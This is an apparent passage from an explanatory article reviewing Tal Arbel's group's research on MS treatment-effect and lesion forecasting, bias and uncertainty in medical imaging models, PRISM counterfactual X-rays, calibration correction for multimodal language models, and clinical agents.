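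Uncertainty can also change which drug is best. The paper gives a hypothetical penalty of (new lesions + 1)², so that many lesions count for much more than a few. The expected penalty is then (mean + 1)² plus the variance. A drug with a mean of 2 lesions and a standard deviation of 3 has an expected penalty of 18, while one with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1 has an expected penalty of 13.25. The second drug is better for a patient who wants to avoid a bad year, although its average is worse.

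The team's most striking result was for laquinimod, which regulators have not approved because it failed in the trial population as a whole. The higher the probability of benefit the model required before recommending the drug, the larger the difference between treated and placebo patients in the recommended group. This suggests that some patients respond to laquinimod, but the team found them by searching old data after the drug had failed, so only a new trial in such patients could confirm it.

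Durso-Finley told MICCAI Daily how a doctor might use the output: "These work, these might work, these don't work." The doctor and patient would then discuss the risks and choose a treatment.

Some patients will have features not seen in earlier trials, and MICCAI Daily says one goal is a model that can detect when it has enough data to make a prediction. The 2023 paper does not test this. The team tested each patient with a model trained on other patients from the same four trials. The branches also learn their variances from trial patients, and nothing in that training forces the variance to rise for someone much older or more disabled. The model could therefore make wrong predictions with low variance for the patients who most need a warning.

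### Forecasts of disability and of lesion maps

Patients care more about disability than about lesion counts, and the group had already studied disability in *Estimating individual treatment effect on disability progression in multiple sclerosis* (Falet, Durso-Finley and colleagues, 2022). Durso-Finley, Barile and colleagues then forecast the whole course of disability in *Probabilistic Temporal Prediction of Continuous Disease Trajectories and Treatment Effects* (2024), using data on more than 3,600 patients from six trials. The trials covered seven drugs, two placebo groups and both relapsing-remitting and secondary progressive MS.

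Their model compresses the first scan and the clinical data into a list of numbers, Z, and moves it forward in time with a stochastic differential equation. In simplified form:

dZ = f(Z, s) dt + g(Z, s) dW

The function f gives the expected direction of change on treatment s, and g sets the size of the random pushes dW. A neural network learns each function. The team ran the equation 30 times per patient with different random pushes and translated each path into disability scores. The average path is the forecast, and the spread of the paths measures its uncertainty. Running the equation again with s set to placebo gives the counterfactual course.

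In her article for CIFAR, Davidson describes this as "accurately predicting clinical disability scores up to two years in advance". The word "accurately" comes from the paper. The scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5, and the model's mean squared error was 0.575, so a typical error is about 0.76 points, or one and a half steps. Errors were larger for predictions further into the future. On this scale, a patient above 5.5 needs a walking cane and one above 6.5 can no longer walk, so an error of that size can matter a great deal.

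Two other neural networks had errors of 0.662 and 0.674. The improvement over the better one is less than 0.06 points in the typical error, and the largest gains came from the one trial in secondary progressive MS. The comparison also omits the simplest forecast, that the patient's score will not change. Disability often changes slowly, and the model's inputs include the starting score, so a reader cannot tell how much of its accuracy comes from predicting change. "Moderately accurate" would be a fairer description than "accurate".

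The uncertainty estimates did better. Among the 30% of natalizumab patients with the most confident forecasts, the squared error was 83% lower than among all patients on the drug. This supports Arbel's statement in ECTRIMS's *Artificial Intelligence in MS*, an article from around October 2024, that a confident prediction "is more likely to be correct".

The evidence on who responds to treatment is weaker. The paper's score for this is the difference between *predicted* changes in disability with and without the drug. Any gap between predicted responders and non-responders therefore results partly from how the score is defined, whereas the 2022 paper compared real lesion counts. Davidson's statement that the model can pinpoint groups of patients who responded is too strong.

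In the conference's published reviews of the paper, one reviewer objected that the team had compared its model with only two others and had not explained how it dealt with differences between the trials' data. Another, who favoured acceptance, asked for validation in prospective studies, in which researchers fix the model before following new patients. Durso-Finley and colleagues replied that no comparable framework existed in medical imaging, and that another group had already standardised the scans and aligned them to a common template. They thanked the second reviewer for ideas for future work but did not take up the request for prospective validation.

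The group's next model generates maps of future lesions. In *Spatio-Temporal Conditional Diffusion Models for Forecasting Future Multiple Sclerosis Lesion Masks*, Favero, Luo and colleagues (2025) used scans from 2,131 patients on six treatments (five drugs and placebo). Their diffusion model starts from random noise and, guided by the patient's scans and treatment, removes it step by step until a map of new lesions remains. Each run gives a slightly different map, and 100 runs together show where lesions are most likely.

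The model beat a baseline that guessed at random based on the overall frequency of lesions in two brain regions. That baseline ignores the drug, so a rule that predicted lesions for patients on placebo and none for those on ocrelizumab might also beat it. A map of where lesions usually form would be harder to beat. *FORESEE-MS* (2026), a protocol for testing such forecasts, uses such a map as its baseline.

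Results within each treatment are more informative. Favero and colleagues measured how often the model ranked a patient who developed new lesions above one who did not, where guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.83 on placebo but only 0.54 on the interferon injected into muscle. It scored 0.87 on ocrelizumab, but that figure is based on very few cases. Only 1.5% of the training patients on that drug had new lesions in the second year, and at that rate a test group of about 57 would contain perhaps one.

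These forecasts also used a scan taken after a year of treatment, which a doctor choosing a first drug doesn't have. For the counterfactual maps, the team retrained the model on earlier scans alone and showed a few examples, which had fewer lesions under stronger drugs. The team left measuring treatment effects to future work. The review *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) points out that visual realism cannot establish that a treatment causes the difference. There is also no agreed test for such models. *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data* (2026), a study of hospital patients with COVID-19, avoided simulating drug choices partly for that reason.

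Favero and colleagues respond to criticism that their baselines are weak by saying that doctors often rely on population statistics when they tell a patient what to expect. They add that the lesions a patient develops are only one of several plausible outcomes, so a reasonable forecast can score badly on standard measures. Both points are fair, but the second also makes the model harder to prove wrong.

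### From trial patients to clinic patients

All these models learned from data on people who had met a trial's entry criteria. *Extrapolating from trials to clinic* (Bielekova, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 MS trials with 46,611 participants. Every trial excluded people with infections or cancer. Among trials in relapsing-remitting MS, 98% excluded anyone who needed a cane and 95% set an age limit, usually 55. In each of the four trials used for the 2022 model, the average age was 37 or 38.

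This is dataset shift in the treatment effect itself. Bielekova and colleagues found that the benefit of MS drugs declines with age while the risks rise. They conclude that treating patients whom the main trials would have excluded is more likely to harm than to help. Their model uses group averages, and they checked it on a single cohort of 488 patients, so the exact boundary is uncertain. But a model trained on younger people might predict a benefit that a patient such as a 62-year-old with a cane would no longer get.

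Other groups have taken the first step of testing a finished model on outside data. *Relapse prediction and individualized treatment-effect modeling in relapsing multiple sclerosis* (Budil, Rožánek and Petrová, 2026) reviews 14 studies of models that predict relapses, four of which estimated treatment effects for individuals. One team developed its model on 843 trial patients and found it moderately accurate on 713 from a separate trial. The highest scores mostly came from small studies or ones with little independent testing, and the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient for routine use. The review doesn't cover the Arbel group's lesion and disability models, but the same caution applies to them because the group has tested them only within its pooled trial data.

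The group's main response has been to gather more data. In April 2025 the International Progressive MS Alliance (2025) announced €675,000 over two years for Arbel to build a causal model of disability and treatment response. The project starts with about 70,000 scans from 12,000 people and will add data from new trials and their extension studies, which follow patients for longer. The larger pool should cover more kinds of patient, but it will still leave out people whom no trial would accept.

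There is no known prospective trial of the group's treatment models. The closest study in MS is Vaknin-Dembinsky, Hurvitz and colleagues' *A novel therapeutic regimen based on the constrained-disorder principles*, in which an algorithm varied how patients took dimethyl fumarate but did not choose between drugs. Patients and doctors knew who was receiving the treatment. The team reports that the approach was safe and feasible, but that the findings cannot establish whether it works.

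## Talks of 2025 and 2026 on bias, language models and agents

Arbel opens her slide deck *Building Trustworthy Medical AI Systems for Safe Clinical Deployment* with the hope behind her 2023 keynote, an AI tool that predicts how each patient would respond to each treatment, and follows it with the line "Promise not yet met!"

Arbel argues that deep learning models can make deadly mistakes, can be biased and are opaque. For example, a doctor cannot see why a classifier labels a chest X-ray as showing pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Her slides are undated, but she most likely made them in 2022 or later, because they cite a study from May 2020 and mention the "first" deep learning model for personalised medicine, which is probably her group's 2022 treatment model.

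Arbel speaks more about bias in her recent talks. In July 2025 she gave a keynote at MIDL in Salt Lake City, where her group also presented PRISM, a tool for exposing spurious correlations. In the abstracts for her 2026 talks at Stanford AIMI and AIME, she proposes counterfactual images and a correction for language models as remedies for hidden bias, and turns to AI agents at the end.

### How bias gets into a model

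The study that Arbel cites in the deck is *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), in which Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases, using X-rays from an archive of 112,120. They trained some networks only on images of men, some only on images of women, and others on a mixture. They used the same number of images from each sex for each disease, so differences in how often men and women had each disease could not explain the results.

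Networks trained on images of one sex did worse on the other. The drop was still significant when the minority sex made up 25% of the training images. A balanced training set did about as well on men as an all-male set of the same size, and about as well on women as an all-female one. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to structural differences between male and female images, which makes it a form of dataset shift within a single archive.

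The archive was 43.5% female, and a second one that confirmed the result was about 40% female. The team did not test an imbalance this mild, so the study is strong evidence that a lopsided dataset does harm, but weaker evidence that models trained on these two archives were biased.

### Fairer predictions, worse uncertainty

Balancing the training data seems the obvious remedy. But Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, found that it can damage the uncertainty estimates that Arbel's earlier talks relied on. They measured a fairness gap:

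gap(τ) = |performance in group A − performance in group B|

Here the performance figures include only predictions whose uncertainty is below a threshold τ. Suppose a model makes more mistakes in group A but gives those mistakes high uncertainty. Lowering τ then excludes them, and the performance gap between groups shrinks. If the gap grows instead, the model is making confident mistakes in one of the groups.

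The team compared an ordinary model with two remedies. The first was a training set with equal numbers from each subgroup. The second, GroupDRO, gives more weight during training to errors on the worse-served group. The table gives results before any filtering, with Dice scores out of 100.

| Task and subgroups | Ordinary | Balanced data | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, accuracy (%): age 60 and over / under 60 | 78.7 / 76.8 | 77.3 / 76.7 | 79.6 / 78.4 |
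| Whole brain tumour, Dice: large / small | 90.3 / 87.0 | 82.3 / 83.5 | 90.0 / 86.5 |
| Enhancing part of tumour, Dice: large / small | 81.8 / 56.1 | 73.9 / 49.0 | 83.2 / 60.1 |

On skin lesions, balancing cut the gap from 1.9 points to 0.6. But as the team filtered out uncertain predictions, the gap grew with balancing and shrank in the ordinary model.

The results for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, were much worse than the averages suggest. The ordinary model recognised 20 of 24 test images from older patients and 13 of 24 from younger ones. The balanced model recognised 4 from older patients and 5 from younger ones. The gap between the age groups nearly closed because the model missed most of the cancers in both. The team had cut the training images of this cancer in older patients from 470 to 52 to match the few images from younger patients.

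With brain tumours, balancing narrowed the gap for the whole tumour mainly by making the model worse on large tumours, and the gap again grew with filtering. For the enhancing part of the tumour, which lights up after contrast agent is injected, the gap stayed at about 25 points.

The third task was to estimate scores on two cognitive tests from the brain scans of 865 people, some with Alzheimer's disease. GroupDRO did best, lowering both the errors and the gap between patients under 70 and those 70 or older. Filtering narrowed the gap further. A model can therefore be fair and also estimate its uncertainty well.

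The balanced models were also trained on far less data, with 8,332 skin images instead of 18,850 and 60 brain scans instead of 198. A small training set can by itself make a model less accurate and its uncertainty estimates less reliable. Mehta and colleagues did not train a model on an equally small unbalanced set, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of balancing the data from the effect of using less of it.

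### New hospitals and scanners

Mehta and colleagues also divided the brain tumour scans by source, though neither 2026 abstract mentions hospitals or scanners. The ordinary model scored 91.1 on whole tumours from one archive and 91.3 on those from other centres. The gap was 2.1 points for the tumour core.

This is a mild test, because scans from both sources were in the training set. According to *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a review of common failures in the field, researchers find this kind of bias by training on one source and testing on another. Such tests have shown lower performance on chest X-rays, brain scans, retinal images and skin images. A hospital whose scans were not in the training set could still get much worse results than these figures.

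Experts at different hospitals may also draw outlines differently. Suppose a model marks 1,000 voxels as tumour. If experts at one hospital mark the same 1,000, the Dice score is 1. If experts at another hospital also include the blurred rim and mark 1,500, the score falls to 2 × 1,000 / (1,000 + 1,500) = 0.8. The model and the scan are the same in both cases, so a lower score at a new site may be due to local drawing habits as well as a failure of the model.

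### PRISM and counterfactual images

Balancing by sex or age requires researchers to know which trait to balance, but a spurious correlation may involve something nobody recorded. Arbel's group looks for such correlations by editing images. In earlier work, listed in Kumar's *Academic Profile*, the group used a separate detector of medical devices to steer the edits, whereas PRISM requires only a change of caption.

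Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, started from Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates pictures from text, and adapted it to chest X-rays in four steps:

1. **Captions.** The CheXpert archive has over 200,000 X-rays with yes-or-no labels. A script turns the labels into sentences, such as one for a patient with pleural effusion and an enlarged heart.
2. **Training.** An encoder compresses each X-ray into a smaller grid of numbers, and the program adds random noise ε. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy grid and the caption, by minimising the average of (ε − predicted ε)².
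3. **Editing.** The program adds noise to one patient's X-ray and removes it again under a changed caption, for example one without the effusion. The method is deterministic, which helps to preserve the rest of the image.
4. **Checking.** The program compares the change in the image, ΔX, with the change in the caption, ΔT, both written as lists of numbers. It calculates (ΔX · ΔT) / (‖ΔX‖ ‖ΔT‖), which is 1 when they point the same way, and discards edits that score below 0.1.

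To test a classifier for spurious correlations, a researcher can remove only the tube or pacemaker from an image and run the classifier again. If the score for effusion drops although the fluid is still there, the classifier was relying on the device. Kumar and colleagues also show the reverse case, in which an older method that used a classifier to guide its edits produced an image the classifier counted as healthy, even though the diseased area had not visibly changed.

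When removing devices, PRISM altered the images less than an older method did (an average difference of 0.031 against 0.091) and shifted a classifier's prediction more (0.845 against 0.781). The second comparison is less reliable because the team used a different classifier for each method.

The team then added PRISM's images to a classifier's training data. Accuracy rose from 80% to 88% for pleural effusion, from 87% to 90% for an enlarged heart, and from 86% to 88% for devices. The original classifier had kept detecting devices after PRISM removed them, but in the example shown, the retrained one did not. The accuracy figures come from the same archive, however, where effusion and devices occur together. A stronger test would use patients with effusion and no devices, or another hospital's X-rays. The team leaves testing on new kinds of data to future work.

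Davidson writes that PRISM lets clinicians ask "what if" questions about a patient's MRI and locate the structures behind the symptoms. The paper's experiments are all on chest X-rays, and none involves clinicians using the tool.

The generator also has biases. When Kumar and colleagues used it to remove an enlarged heart from an X-ray, the pacemaker disappeared too, but it stayed when they removed an effusion. Doctors can treat an enlarged heart with a pacemaker, so the two probably occur together in the archive, and the generator had learned the association. In another case, removing devices made the patient look more female.

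Suppose a classifier's score for effusion falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after that second edit. The cause might be the missing device or the apparent change of sex, and the researcher can't tell which. The team checked that reconstructing an image without editing it barely changes the classifier's output, and that, in its examples, an edit leaves other labels unchanged. But the classifier used for these checks was trained on the same archive and may have the same blind spots.

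A generator that has absorbed an archive's biases can be useful for studying that archive. The vanishing pacemaker revealed a pattern in the researchers' data, and in a related paper on Kumar's list the group presents this as a way to discover hidden relationships. Such a generator is much less safe for judging a classifier, because that requires an edit that changes only one thing.

### Confidence in language models that read images

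In both 2026 abstracts, Arbel says she will present ways to correct calibration bias in multimodal large language models, which accept images as well as text. A model's stated confidence can match its accuracy overall but not within a subgroup, and the smaller the subgroup, the less its errors affect the overall figure. Suppose a model states 80% confidence for each of 1,000 patients and is right for 81% of 900 of them and 71% of the other 100. It is right for 729 + 71 = 800 patients, so its confidence matches its overall accuracy, although it is overconfident by nine percentage points for the smaller group and underconfident by one for the larger.

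In *Exposing and Mitigating Calibration Biases and Demographic Unfairness in MLLM Few-Shot In-Context* (2025), Shen, Szeto and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for this problem. They gave the model four solved cases, each with an image, the patient's sex or age and the diagnosis, and then a new image to classify. They calculated the average distance between confidence and accuracy in each subgroup and defined the gap as the difference between subgroups. In the invented example, the gap is 9 − 1 = 8 points.

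Their correction, CALIN, needs no retraining and no extra labelled patients. It begins with a question that has no image attached, such as whether "an arbitrary fundus" (the back of an eye) shows glaucoma. Without an image, the team reasons, the answer should be 50% yes and 50% no. If the model gives 70% and 30%, CALIN divides its later scores by these figures and rescales them:

a = P(yes) / 0.7, b = P(no) / 0.3

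corrected P(yes) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

This correction changes an answer of 70% yes to 50%, and 90% to about 72%. CALIN then repeats the question with the patient's sex or age included to get a correction for each subgroup. Because these subgroup corrections can be erratic, CALIN uses a value between the subgroup correction and the general one, moving closer to the general correction when the two differ widely.

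The table shows the results before and after correction. Accuracy is in per cent and the other figures are in percentage points.

| Task | Accuracy | Overall calibration error | Gap by age | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, 364 patients | 78.3 → 78.6 | 19.1 → 6.0 | 19.4 → 9.5 | 4.8 → 1.5 |
| Skin cancer, 1,062 patients | 74.8 → 74.8 | 23.7 → 2.7 | 30.3 → 3.1 | 5.0 → 4.4 |
| Pleural effusion, 1,062 patients | 66.4 → 68.6 | 28.1 → 17.1 | 23.3 → 1.6 | 4.9 → 3.7 |

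Age mattered far more than sex, and CALIN reduced every gap without lowering accuracy. Both of its stages contribute, since on the skin images the subgroup correction alone cut accuracy to 64.9% and the general correction alone left the age gap at 29.8 points.

The confidence figures can be unreliable even when the gap is small. For pleural effusion, the age gap almost vanished, but the figures were still off by 17 points on average, so the model was about equally unreliable for young and old patients. The gap also doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. A model that is overconfident by ten points for women and underconfident by ten for men has a gap of zero, yet its errors would mislead doctors in opposite ways.

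The 50% starting point can also be challenged. Glaucoma is more common in old age, so the estimated chance of glaucoma in an unseen eye should be higher for a 75-year-old than for a 25-year-old. CALIN treats that difference as bias and corrects for it.

In the conference's published reviews, two reviewers recommended acceptance. The third recommended rejection because Shen and colleagues had tested a single commercial model, had compared it only with weak alternatives, and had not settled whether hospitals could send private scans to such a service. The team replied that no established method existed for comparison and agreed that testing more models was important future work.

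The choice of the four solved cases may matter too. *BiasICL* (2025), a study of three commercial models on skin and chest images, found that the models favoured whichever diagnosis was most frequent among the examples. In *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025), Li, Gu and colleagues choose examples that are relevant to the new image and balanced by demographic group, and report smaller disparities by gender, race and ethnicity. A hospital could combine this method with CALIN, since CALIN adjusts the confidence afterwards.

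### Agents and transparent reasoning

Arbel ends both 2026 abstracts by discussing agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps. A clinical agent might fetch last year's scan, run a segmentation program on it and the current scan, and compare the lesion counts. She writes that such agents hold "immense promise for unlocking transparent reasoning", but neither abstract includes a result from her group's own agents. Davidson describes Arbel as exploring agents.

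An agent can keep a log of its steps, which supports part of the claim. A doctor can use the log to check that the agent opened the right scan and to see what the segmentation program returned. A single network that turns a scan into a forecast leaves no such record. But the log doesn't show why the agent chose one diagnosis over another. For that, the doctor depends on the language model's explanation, which may not describe how the model reached its answer.

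In a small example of the problem from the PRISM paper, Kumar and colleagues asked two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaVA-Med, whether an X-ray showed pleural effusion. Both answered yes for the original image and no after PRISM had removed the fluid. The team took the responses as a sign of correct reasoning. However, Claude described fluid on the right side only, while LLaVA-Med described it on both sides, so at least one model gave the right answer with a wrong description. A single pair of images cannot show how often this happens.

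Written reasoning can still help a doctor judge an answer. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026), a language model answered ten diagnostic questions about the reasoning that another model, Qwen3-8B, had written. The researchers used the results, together with the topic of the question Qwen was answering, to adjust the confidence in Qwen's answers. On all four datasets, this lowered the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, compared with using the topic alone. The reasoning therefore contained clues about whether the answer was right, even if it was not a true account of how Qwen reached it.

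Arbel's group already has a tool for a stricter test. Suppose an agent attributes its diagnosis of effusion to fluid at the base of the lung, and the X-ray also shows a chest tube. Researchers could remove only the fluid from the image, then only the tube. If the diagnosis changes only when the tube is removed, the explanation was false. Kumar and colleagues tested the two language models only by removing fluid. The full test would also need a generator that can remove a tube without changing anything else, which PRISM cannot yet do reliably.
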